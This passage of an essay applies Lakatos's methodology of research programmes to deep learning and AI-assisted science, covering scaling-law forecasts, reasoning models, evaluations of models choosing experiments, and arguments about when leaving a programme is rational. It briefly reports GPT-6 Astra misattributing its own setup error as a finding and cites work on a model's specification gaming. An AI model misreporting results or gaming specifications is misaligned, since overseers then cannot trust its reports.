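The people who lead a field can hold rivals back too. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field in the life sciences when one of its stars dies early. The star's collaborators then publish less in the field, while other scientists publish more. These newcomers draw on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their papers become highly cited. In a 2015 version of the study, which covered 452 such deaths, articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6% on average.

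The timing of a scientist's death is usually unrelated to the state of the field, so the death itself probably caused much of the change. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the newcomers already had the skills to contribute but were reluctant to challenge a living leader. They also found that outsiders entered only where the remaining scientists were less hostile to foreign ideas. Labor was therefore not the only constraint, and giving every group more agents would not remove the barrier to entry. Doing so might even strengthen the barrier if the leaders controlled most of the agents.

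The study supports the narrow point that a field can go years without contributions from capable people who have different ideas. It does not show that the newcomers rejected anyone's hard core, since they may have brought new methods to the same questions. Citations also measure attention rather than confirmed predictions.

### AI and the range of topics

Djajadikerta cites *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), as a sign of narrowing. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and found 310,957 among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Early-career researchers who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner than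 those who did not.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, and papers on similar topics lie close together. The researchers then drew batches of papers, found the centre c of each batch, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

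where pᵢ is the position of paper i. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. AI papers were also more concentrated on particular problems, mostly ones with plenty of data.

The 4.63% figure is a difference in distance that depends on the single farthest paper in each batch, although Hao and colleagues describe it as a reduction in the volume of topics. It does not mean that one topic in twenty has disappeared. It also compares two groups of papers, and the AI group makes up only 0.75% of the total. Adding narrow papers to a field does not narrow the whole field unless scientists give up other topics to write them. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and most of the AI in their data is older than today's agents.

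A programme can narrow without degenerating. Newton's programme made much of its early progress on a small set of problems about the motions of planets, moons and comets. Candidate-gene researchers tested almost 200 genes, and their programme still degenerated. Concentrating on fewer questions can help expose errors because more people check the same result, a benefit that Hao and colleagues also mention. The danger of narrowing, as with Djajadikerta's hypernormal science, is that a programme may have no rival when its predictions begin to fail.

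They also found that papers building on the same AI paper are less likely to cite one another, with such engagement down 22%. If many researchers start from the same famous paper and ignore one another's work, they may produce many separate fixes but no connected series of theories to which Lakatos's standard could apply. Citations are only a rough guide to whether researchers ignore one another, because scientists can learn from work they do not cite.

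AI can also spread research across more topics. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. This fits Hao and colleagues' observation that AI-assisted research goes where the data are, because AlphaFold supplied data on neglected proteins. But the rate of experimental structure determination has hardly changed, so AlphaFold has widened the choice of questions without yet adding many experimental tests of protein structure.

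## Deep learning research as a test case

AI companies are applying automated research labor first to AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Their field is deep learning, in which researchers train a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, on examples instead of programming a system's behaviour by hand. Lakatos died long before deep learning took its present form, so applying his test means first deciding what the field's hard core is.

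### Where to draw the line

A plausible hard core is that large networks trained by gradient descent become more capable as they get more data and computing power. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers by small amounts to reduce its errors. The protective belt would include the architecture (how the units connect), the mixture of training data, the training objective (what counts as an error) and the extra computation that a trained model may use to produce an answer. When a large model performs worse than expected, researchers usually blame one of these. The programme's plan is to scale up, find what limits the gains, and remove it.

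Other people would draw the line between the core and the protective belt elsewhere. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge, and he named search and learning as the two that scale. If that is the core, gradient descent belongs to the belt. A narrower core would be that learning to predict text is enough for general ability, which moves the training objective out of the belt. One could also deny that there is a core, because many researchers would drop neural networks if something else worked better. Where the line is drawn can determine whether a change counts as a fix within the programme or a change of programme.

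### Scaling laws as predictions

A higher test score is weak evidence for the core. Researchers tune their models for well-known tests, and almost anyone would expect a better-funded model to do better, so the prediction resembles those Meehl complained about, which give only the direction of a difference. A number stated in advance, for a model that nobody has trained yet, is a much better candidate for a novel prediction. Scaling laws supply such numbers. A common form is

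L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and researchers fit a, b and L∞ to small models. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that b was about 0.05. At that value, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

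OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes the best-known forecast. Staff fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to forecast its final loss on some of the company's own code, without looking at the run's partial results. The forecast was very accurate. In Worrall's terms, GPT-4's loss was a real test of the curve, because the smaller models' results had already fixed the free parameters.

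It tested the curve, though, and the curve does not follow from the hard core, which is only the claim that ability grows. Like Planck's first radiation formula, scaling laws fit the measurements well but have no agreed explanation. Loss also differs from ability. The same report mentions a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues extended such forecasts to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gradient descent strengthens whatever earned a reward. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run (a GPU is the type of chip that trains these models), and it predicted the success rate at 100,000 GPU-hours well. That forecast covered only twice the compute used to fit the curve, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4. The leading companies now rarely publish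 the losses of their largest models, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate forecasts like GPT-4's were in 2026.

Forecasts that extend past trends in AI ability have sometimes been far too low. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research, and found that this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Over nine months, the old rate gives growth by a factor of about 1.6, and the new rate gives a factor of eight. Defenders of the core can welcome the extra ability, but they did not predict how much there would be. The quality of the models' final results, however, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so the surprise depends on what one measures. Measuring is also becoming harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,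 2026), an assessment by the evaluation group METR.

Deep learning's record of novel predictions is therefore good for loss and much patchier for ability, which is what the core is about.

### Reasoning models: progress or rescue

Until 2024, most of the gains in language models came from pre-training, in which a network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In September of that year OpenAI released o1, which it had trained further by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Other companies soon released their own reasoning models.

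There is a good case that this was progressive. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Scaling laws for pre-training gave no reason to expect the second result, because they do not include thinking time. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek found the same kind of effect in January 2025, when reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on that exam from about 16% to 71%.

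The case for a rescue starts with pre-training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It solved 37% of the same exam, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, solved 87%. On this reading, researchers met an anomaly, found gains elsewhere, and kept saying that compute brings ability. They can now spend compute on pre-training, reinforcement learning or thinking time, and credit whichever worked. The method also works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, which is a narrower success than the core seems to imply.

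A rescue can still be progress by Lakatos's standard, as the discovery of Neptune was, and reasoning models passed an equivalent test. It is harder to say whether the move to reasoning models was ad hoc₃, meaning outside the programme's plan, but in this case the plan was recorded beforehand. Sutton had named search and learning in 2019, and Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo had combined reinforcement learning with extra computation at each move in 2016. So the move follows from the broad plan. For anyone whose core claim was that predicting text is enough, it was closer to a change of programme.

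The charge of rescue does point to a real problem, because the core has become harder to contradict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its 2026 model, credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Duhem's problem applies to successes too. When a company changes several parts of the belt at once, outsiders cannot tell which change caused the success.

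### How well models choose experiments

Whether agents can extend this programme depends partly on how well they choose what to try. TasteVal tests this separately from programming skill. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words, and a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The eight tasks are unpublished and include selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

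They then compared how much compute the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of compute and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with it cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a run by an expert. Computer time limits how many ideas the field can test, so choosing experiments better helps as much as adding chips.

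The result holds for problems where a quick and reliable score shows whether an idea helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of that drop, but most research problems have no scoring method.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest humans began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

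### Reused ideas and first attempts

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined published components, and a few changed a component's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent any components either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components, and 8% changed a component's structure. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not have needed any.

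Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in November none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

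An example from the previous month shows why a first attempt is risky. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In Duhem's terms, it blamed the wrong member of the group, since the fault lay in the set-up.

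In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention directly by giving two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a new training method. They compared the results with a method from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved none. The comparison uses only one human paper, chosen because it succeeded, so most human projects would probably fall short of it too.

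Models also seem weaker at choosing problems than at choosing experiments. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions of each field but were far behind on concrete approaches.

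These results suggest that, for now, agents would mostly extend the existing programme. They combine known parts quickly and cheaply, which helps to use up a plan's good ideas, but developing a rival hard core would require the kind of work they do worst. The evidence concerns models from a single year of very fast change, so this conclusion may not hold for long.

### Whether engineering needs the test

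One could object that none of this is science in Lakatos's sense. Engineers want performance, so a fix that improves a model succeeds even if it predicts nothing and nobody knows why it works. Much of deep learning fits this description. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which two older models got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. It would make no sense to call that degenerating, because nobody was defending a theory.

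The objection holds for individual fixes like this one, but not for the claims companies rely on when deciding what to fund. A company that pays for a training run ten times larger than its last relies on a prediction about what it will get, and that prediction can fail. The claim that an improvement found on a small model will carry over to a large one can also fail.

One of TasteVal's side experiments comes close to measuring this kind of foresight. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and earlier results from the same runs, then predicted each score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the error by the typical change between successive scores in that run. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation accounts for at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. An engineer can try everything instead of relying on such predictions,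 but only while trials require few resources.

### Shifting definitions of AGI

According to an argument from an online forum, the field is degenerating by Lakatos's standard, as shown by repeated redefinitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Before 2020 the term meant human-level ability in all domains. When chatbots could hold a human-like conversation but reasoned badly, researchers proposed graded levels of AGI. That adjustment was fair, according to the argument, but later definitions were less demanding. OpenAI defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and in 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that existing systems already qualify, using a definition that left out embodiment and autonomy. On this view, each change accommodated a disappointing result without yielding any predictions.

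Part of the history is wrong, since OpenAI's definition dates from its 2018 charter, well before the disappointments it supposedly absorbed. More importantly, a definition of AGI is not part of the protective belt, because no scaling law depends on it. A researcher could stop using the term without changing any forecast of loss.

Defenders of the same argument took scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, as confirmation that models cannot handle truly new tasks. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, so that prediction has failed, and its defenders would now need to amend their argument too.

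The argument counts against forecasts of when AGI will arrive. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought AGI was here. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, set a bar that covers only intellectual work at a computer, and still judged that Fable 5.2 was only "almost" there. Later that month, the same model failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee. These verdicts may be consistent, because each is based on a different bar. Anyone who predicts AGI by a certain year without saying which bar they mean can claim success or ask for more time, whatever happens.

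## Whether it can be rational to leave a programme that is still being extended

Lakatos let the supporters of any programme ask for more time, however badly it was doing. His critics wondered whether anyone could then have a good reason to leave. Leaving a programme here means rejecting it in Lakatos's sense, "the decision to cease working on it". This differs from ceasing to believe the programme's hard core, though people often do both at once.

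The argument that leaving is never rational goes like this:

1. Workers can always find another fix.
2. A degenerating programme can always recover.
3. Nobody can set a time limit that separates the programmes that will recover from those that will not.
4. So there is no moment at which a worker must leave.
5. So leaving is never rational.

The first premise comes from Duhem, history supports the second, and Lakatos accepted the third. Together they make the fourth step plausible, but the fifth does not follow from it, because being allowed to stay in a programme for as long as one likes does not mean being forbidden to leave.

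Suppose a woman is waiting for a bus. Buses come at random, every ten minutes on average, and she starts out 90% sure that the service is running today. However long she has waited, a bus may still come in the next minute, and she never reaches a minute at which she has to give up. But after 22 minutes without a bus, the odds that the service is running are only even, and after 50 minutes the probability is about 6%. She can reasonably walk home at either point, and her choice will depend on how far she has to walk.

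The second premise also proves too much, because it is true of every programme that anyone has abandoned, including the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. If a possible recovery obliged people to stay, chemists would still have to work on the phlogiston theory. Agents could keep more old programmes going than people could, but those programmes would still compete for tests. The argument therefore shows at most that staying is never irrational.

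### Lakatos on staying and leaving

Lakatos distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. Kepler's elliptical orbits contradicted Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets round the sun, but Lakatos wrote in 1968 that only Newton's theory made anyone reject Descartes's. In 1970 he argued that scientists have an objective, rather than psychological, reason to give up a programme's hard core when a rival programme explains everything the old one got right and also predicts more.

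Lakatos denied that there is any "instant rationality", because it can take decades to see which rival is ahead. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, long seemed to lag behind a theory that did without molecules. It overtook its rival only in 1905, when Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. A physicist comparing the two in 1890 could have reasoned correctly and still chosen the theory that later lost. Lakatos had once believed that every programme has a natural saturation point, but he later gave up the idea.

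He therefore held that one may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, provided one does not deny its "poor public record". He wrote that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game", and irrational only to deceive oneself about the risk.

Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, but he thought editors should refuse their papers, since most would only restate the programme's position or explain away contrary evidence. He also thought research foundations should refuse to fund it. Its supporters could then carry on mostly in private. He admitted that these decisions take common sense and that people may dispute them.

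Cheap labor weakens the financial part of this sanction. At the earlier rate of $17 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year costs $34,000, which a determined supporter could pay without a foundation's help. Refusing telescope time or laboratory space would still hurt, because agents do not make those much cheaper.

Lakatos wrote less about leaving a programme. He said that when one programme is progressing and its rival is degenerating, scientists "tend to join the progressive programme", and he called this the rationale of scientific revolutions. So he plainly thought it rational to leave for a better programme, but it is less clear what he thought about leaving when there is no better one to join.

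### Marxism and leaving without a rival

Some of Lakatos's remarks suggest that one should not leave a programme that is still being extended. He wrote that there was never any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, even though it had long stretches of trouble. Many chemists left it for programmes that offered easier successes, which he attributed to "mob-psychology". But elsewhere he wrote that a hard core might have to be abandoned once its programme stops anticipating novel facts, without mentioning a rival programme.

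The philosopher Ian Hacking took Lakatos to mean that nobody should abandon a theory without a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this reading, because it implies that holding a theory with every mark of falsehood is better than admitting ignorance. Its main evidence is that Lakatos seems to have thought people may give up Marxism, and perhaps should, although no other programme made better predictions about the fate of capitalism. He probably also agreed with Popper that nobody can predict the broad course of history. If so, no such rival could exist, and a rule that required one would hold Marxists to their programme forever.

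His remarks fit together better if we distinguish what a scientific community does from what one person does. A community eliminates a programme when it stops treating the programme as a viable option, but a chemist can stop working on Prout's hypothesis without asking the community to eliminate it. The remark about mob psychology still doesn't fit well, because it is about individuals.

Waiting for a better rival also raises a practical problem, because somebody has to build it. Motterlini, in *For and Against Method* (1999), gives the example of the French physicist Augustin Fresnel. The wave theory of light was not clearly the best available when Fresnel took it up in the early nineteenth century, and his work made it so. Lakatos allowed scientists to work on two rival programmes at once, but few people have time for that. If nobody could leave the leading programme before a better one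 existed, better ones would be rare.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

The best-known criticism of Lakatos on this point came from his friend Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who called himself an epistemological anarchist. They planned a joint book in which Feyerabend would attack rational method and Lakatos would defend it. Feyerabend published his half, *Against Method*, in 1975 and dedicated it to Lakatos, calling him a "fellow-anarchist".

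According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards either tell scientists what to do or they do not. If they do, scientists must leave degenerating programmes and funders must stop paying for them. This would end some programmes that were about to recover, so the standards would forbid some of the best science. Lakatos had made the same complaint about Popper's rules.

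If the standards instead only describe how each programme has done so far, scientists may do whatever they like, provided they are frank about it. Feyerabend argued that this hardly differs from "anything goes", the slogan people associate with his position. The encyclopedia extends his political comparison to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone.

Kuhn had also wanted criteria that scientists could use at the time to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one, and said that without them Lakatos had told us "nothing at all". Feyerabend thought that without a time limit the standards had no practical force and were "verbal ornaments". But he also thought any limit would be arbitrary, since an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. The philosopher Alan Musgrave asked Lakatos, with whom he had studied, in a letter when loyalty to a programme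 stops being reasonable and needs a psychological explanation.

Lakatos replied that Kuhn and Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. This is a fair answer to Kuhn, because anyone can check today whether a programme's fixes have so far predicted anything new and whether observation has borne out any of those predictions. Kuhn's demand is unreasonable only if it also requires the criteria to show what the programme will do next.

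It is a weaker answer to Feyerabend, because telling foundations to refuse money is advice. In an imaginary dialogue that Motterlini based on the writings of Lakatos and Feyerabend, Feyerabend complains that Lakatos uses institutional pressure to get what his standards cannot get by argument. He also compares the standards to a law that lets a thief steal as much as he likes and praises him as honest if he admits it. Motterlini credits Musgrave with another comparison, to a cookbook whose author explains how to make pizza and then lets readers cook however they please, so long as they write down what they did.

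Feyerabend had been sending Lakatos versions of the argument for about six years when Lakatos died in February 1974, before writing his half of the book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos cheerfully threatens to take Feyerabend to pieces in the surviving letters but does not answer the dilemma.

Feyerabend may not have meant to show that every choice between programmes is arbitrary. Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, reads the argument as a reductio ad absurdum, in which Feyerabend adopts his opponents' assumption that rationality consists of universal rules that hold at all times, to show that it leads to absurdity. Farrell thinks Feyerabend rejected this assumption but still believed that people can judge a particular case well or badly. On that reading, the dilemma rules out a general timetable for leaving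 programmes, but it does not make leaving any particular one irrational.

### Musgrave's reply

Lakatos and Worrall both denied that a theory of scientific method should give working scientists advice. Musgrave disagreed, and *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* (online 2022) examines a deductive argument he gave for his view. Answering Feyerabend in *Method or Madness?* (1976), he suggested that the advice should go to the scientific community as a whole, which ought to put more effort into progressive programmes than into degenerating ones. The advice would not require any particular scientist to switch programmes.

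This avoids both sides of the dilemma. A degenerating programme keeps some of its workers, so it can still recover, and the standards are no longer empty, because a funder who gave that programme most of the money would violate them. Motterlini, citing Lakatos and Worrall, has his fictional Lakatos give a similar reply, that most but not all resources should go to the better programme.

The reply assumes that a programme that has been making progress is more likely than its rival to continue making it. Lakatos could not prove this or claim to. He urged Popper to accept a "whiff" of inductivism, meaning a conjecture that success of the right kind is a sign of getting closer to the truth. Without this conjecture, a programme's record gives no reason to choose one programme over another, and hardly any scientist chooses projects as if the record were irrelevant.

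This advice to the community also leaves the individual without an answer. If 80 of a community's 100 members ought to move, each member can claim to be one of the other 20. But the advice can be right only if it is reasonable for most of the 100 to leave, so it contradicts the claim that leaving is never rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos, which Musgrave co-wrote, refers to his 1976 paper. Its June 2026 revision still calls this "very much, an open problem".

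### Two programmes that recovered

The weight a possible recovery deserves depends partly on how recoveries happen. When Stas declared Prout's hypothesis unfounded in 1860, the Swiss chemist Jean Charles de Marignac immediately replied that Stas's measurements were exact, but that imperfect methods might still explain why they disagreed with Prout. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas. He argued that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, there would be ways to separate them, and since nobody could, they must all be alike. In 1931 Harold Urey and his colleagues found hydrogen atoms with twice the usual mass.

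Marignac was right, but staying with Prout's programme would not have helped Stas. The solution came from research on radioactivity, which Lakatos describes as a distant programme. Without that stimulus, he writes, Prout's followers never dreamt of building powerful centrifuges to separate the elements. Stas died in 1891, some twenty years before Rutherford's school found the solution. The solution also changed what the hypothesis meant, because the near-whole-number weights belong to each separate kind of atom, and ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds. A hard core can therefore recover in an altered form even though the people who left it decided sensibly.

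The other case embarrassed Lakatos's own school. In 1974 Peter Urbach, one of his followers, compared two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ scores. The hereditarian programme attributed the differences to genes, and the environmentalist programme attributed them to upbringing and circumstances. Urbach judged the environmentalist programme to be degenerating compared with its rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos had helped and encouraged him.

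In 1987, thirteen years after Urbach's verdict, the political scientist James Flynn reported that average scores in fourteen countries had risen by between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. Genes cannot change that fast, so the environment must be able to produce very large differences. Flynn's finding removed a main reason for thinking that the environment was too weak to explain the differences between groups living at the same time, though it did not by itself explain them. According to the encyclopedia, it put the environmentalist programme in the lead.

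Much of Flynn's evidence came from tests taken before 1974, so Urbach's verdict was in a sense out of date when he published it. Nobody had yet put the old scores together. Agents that can search archives with little effort might shorten such delays. They might also make it more reasonable to leave a programme, since one that still has no successes after a thorough search of the existing data has a worse record than one whose data nobody has examined.

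Motterlini's Lakatos says that in the history of physics, nobody who kept to a badly degenerating programme when a progressive one was available has ever revived it. If this is true, leaving has the better record. Prout's hypothesis is not a clear counterexample, because the rescue came from outside the programme. The environmentalists did recover against a rival that Urbach had rated as progressive, but the claim covers only physics. It would be more persuasive with a count of the programmes that people left and how many of those later revived.

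### What a fix costs

Some philosophers have tried to replace the question of when to leave a programme with the question of how confident to be in it. Jon Dorling proposed this in *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem* (1979). He treated a scientist's confidence in each hypothesis as a probability and used Bayes' rule to revise it after a failed prediction. Both the core and the auxiliary hypothesis lose some probability, but not necessarily the same amount.

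Colin Howson and Urbach applied the method to Prout in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). They imagined a chemist who is 90% sure of Prout's hypothesis and 60% sure that the methods for measuring atomic weights are reliable. Chlorine then turns out to have a fractional weight. If Prout is wrong, the chance of getting that particular value is 0.01. If Prout is right, the methods must be unreliable, which has a probability of 0.4, and the chance of the value is then 0.02. So the result has a probability of

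0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 if Prout is right, and 0.01 if Prout is wrong.

The chemist's confidence in Prout's hypothesis falls from 90% to about 88%, while confidence in the methods falls from 60% to 7%. A chemist with these opinions would be right to blame the methods, as Prout's followers did.

Michael Strevens gave a more general formula in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). Let h be the core and a the auxiliary hypothesis, and suppose that an observation matters only because it shows that they cannot both be true. The new probability of the core is

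P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

where P(a|h) is the probability of the auxiliary hypothesis if the core is true. If the core starts at 90% and the auxiliary hypothesis at 60%, the core falls to 78%. If the auxiliary hypothesis starts at 99%, the core falls to 8%. In the second case a scientist has strong grounds for giving up the core after a single failure, with no rival in sight. Duhem was right that logic does not determine where the fault lies, but scientists often have good independent evidence that their instruments work.

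Most programmes fail more gradually. Suppose a scientist thinks a core 1,000 times as likely as its rival. Ten anomalies then turn up, all of which the rival predicts outright. The old core can accommodate each one only with a fix that has a probability of one half. Every fix halves the odds:

1,000 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1,000/1,024 ≈ 0.98

The two programmes are now about equally likely, although no single anomaly did much damage and every one of them has an explanation. The number of anomalies it takes to get there depends on how plausible the fixes are:

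| Probability of each fix | Anomalies that bring 1,000 to 1 down to about even |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3 |

This calculation also shows why rivals matter. If the rival gives each anomaly a probability of only one half, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 no matter how many anomalies appear. A vague alternative such as "some other theory is true" usually does no better, because it seldom makes specific predictions.

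Marxism is different because its early predictions were bold. One was that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. Suppose a person with no theory of history gives a probability of three quarters to its breaking out elsewhere, while a Marxist, who allows that something might interfere, gives one tenth. The revolution's breaking out elsewhere then divides the odds on Marxism by 7.5, and three such failures divide them by about 420. Someone could reasonably leave after that, even with no other programme to join.

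A programme can also recover on this account. A success like the discovery of Neptune, which would happen by luck about once in 180 tries, can multiply the odds on a core by as much as 180, enough to offset seven fixes of probability one half. A fix that predicts nothing new lowers the odds and cannot raise them again, so the method gives a reason for Lakatos's preference for novel predictions.

The halving assumes that the anomalies need separate fixes, but a shared fix has to be developed only once. For Prout's followers, a single discovery eventually explained most of the fractional weights. Workers in a degenerating programme will hope that their anomalies have a common explanation, and sometimes the anomalies do.

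The starting odds are also a matter of opinion. A scientist who begins at a million to one needs twenty such anomalies to reach even odds, and after ten is still at nearly 1,000 to 1. The Bayesian answer therefore gives Feyerabend no time limit that everyone must accept. But each scientist can use it to work out whether their own opinions still support the programme, and may find that they no longer do.

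### Searching harder

A small group may fail to think of a fix that a thousand agents would find in an afternoon, but finding it does not generally make the core more probable. The one half in the calculation is the probability that some suitable fix is true if the core is true, whether or not anyone thinks of it.

Suppose a planet strays from its predicted path and, if Newton's theory is right, the probability that an unseen planet is responsible is one half. Agents list 10,000 possible orbits for the unseen planet. If the orbits are equally likely, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and together they still add up to one half. A longer list makes the programme look better defended, but it doesn't make the programme's core more likely to be true.

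The exception is a possibility that nobody had allowed for, such as the chemically identical atoms that rescued Prout's hypothesis. Anyone who had thought of them in 1860 should have raised the probability that the hypothesis could survive the measurements. If agents found enough such possibilities to raise the probability of each of the ten fixes from 0.5 to 0.7, the odds after ten anomalies would be 28 to 1 instead of about even. But a new possibility should get the probability it deserved before anyone knew about the anomaly. People who have just thought of a way to save their theory are not well placed to judge that, and agents working for them may not be either.

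When the proposed fixes are tested and fail, the odds on the core fall further than when the fixes are only listed. Suppose astronomers search 80% of the possible orbits and find no planet. If the core is true, the probability that an unseen planet is responsible and has escaped the search is 0.5 × 0.2, or one tenth. The anomaly now divides the odds by ten instead of two. After three such anomalies, a scientist who began at 1,000 to 1 would be at even odds, while the agents could still be proposing orbits that nobody had searched.

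## Believing a programme and working on it

The odds on a hard core indicate how strongly a scientist should believe it, but they do not settle whether she should work on it. People often work on ideas they doubt, and they often neglect ones they believe. According to Nyrup's 2017 thesis, the philosophers Larry Laudan and Philip Quinn had each pointed this out by 1973. Laudan made the distinction well known in his book *Progress and Its Problems* (1977).

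### Laudan's two attitudes

Laudan distinguishes accepting a programme, which means treating its theories as if they were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it, for instance by stating its theories more exactly, applying them to new phenomena or testing them. He drew this distinction to answer an argument he found in Kuhn, Lakatos and Feyerabend, that science is irrational because scientists take up theories that have less evidence behind them than rival theories do. Taking up such a theory need not be irrational if it only means working on it.

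Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that Laudan set separate tests for accepting a programme and pursuing it. Scientists should accept the programme that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but they can always rationally pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. Suppose an old programme has solved 100 problems and solves two more a year, while a young one has solved ten and solves five more a year. Scientists should then accept the old programme for the next thirty years, but they may start work on the young one today.

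Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that Laudan's rule assumes recent trends will continue, even though a programme may be slow only because few people work on it. General relativity had a very productive decade after 1915, then stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 before it revived. The rule would have favoured other programmes throughout those thirty years, although Duerr and Fischer think general relativity stagnated mostly for lack of attention.

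Scaled research labor makes this second objection more serious, because a sponsor can speed up a programme's progress by paying for more agents. If one programme solves 50 problems a year with 1,000 agents and another solves five with ten agents, the first progresses ten times as fast but solves a tenth as many problems per agent. Someone deciding where to work needs to know what one more worker would add.

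### Endorsing what one does not believe

Belief and work can combine in four ways:

| | Works on the programme | Does not work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the hard core | A typical worker in a successful programme | Someone who thinks the programme is right but has little left to discover |
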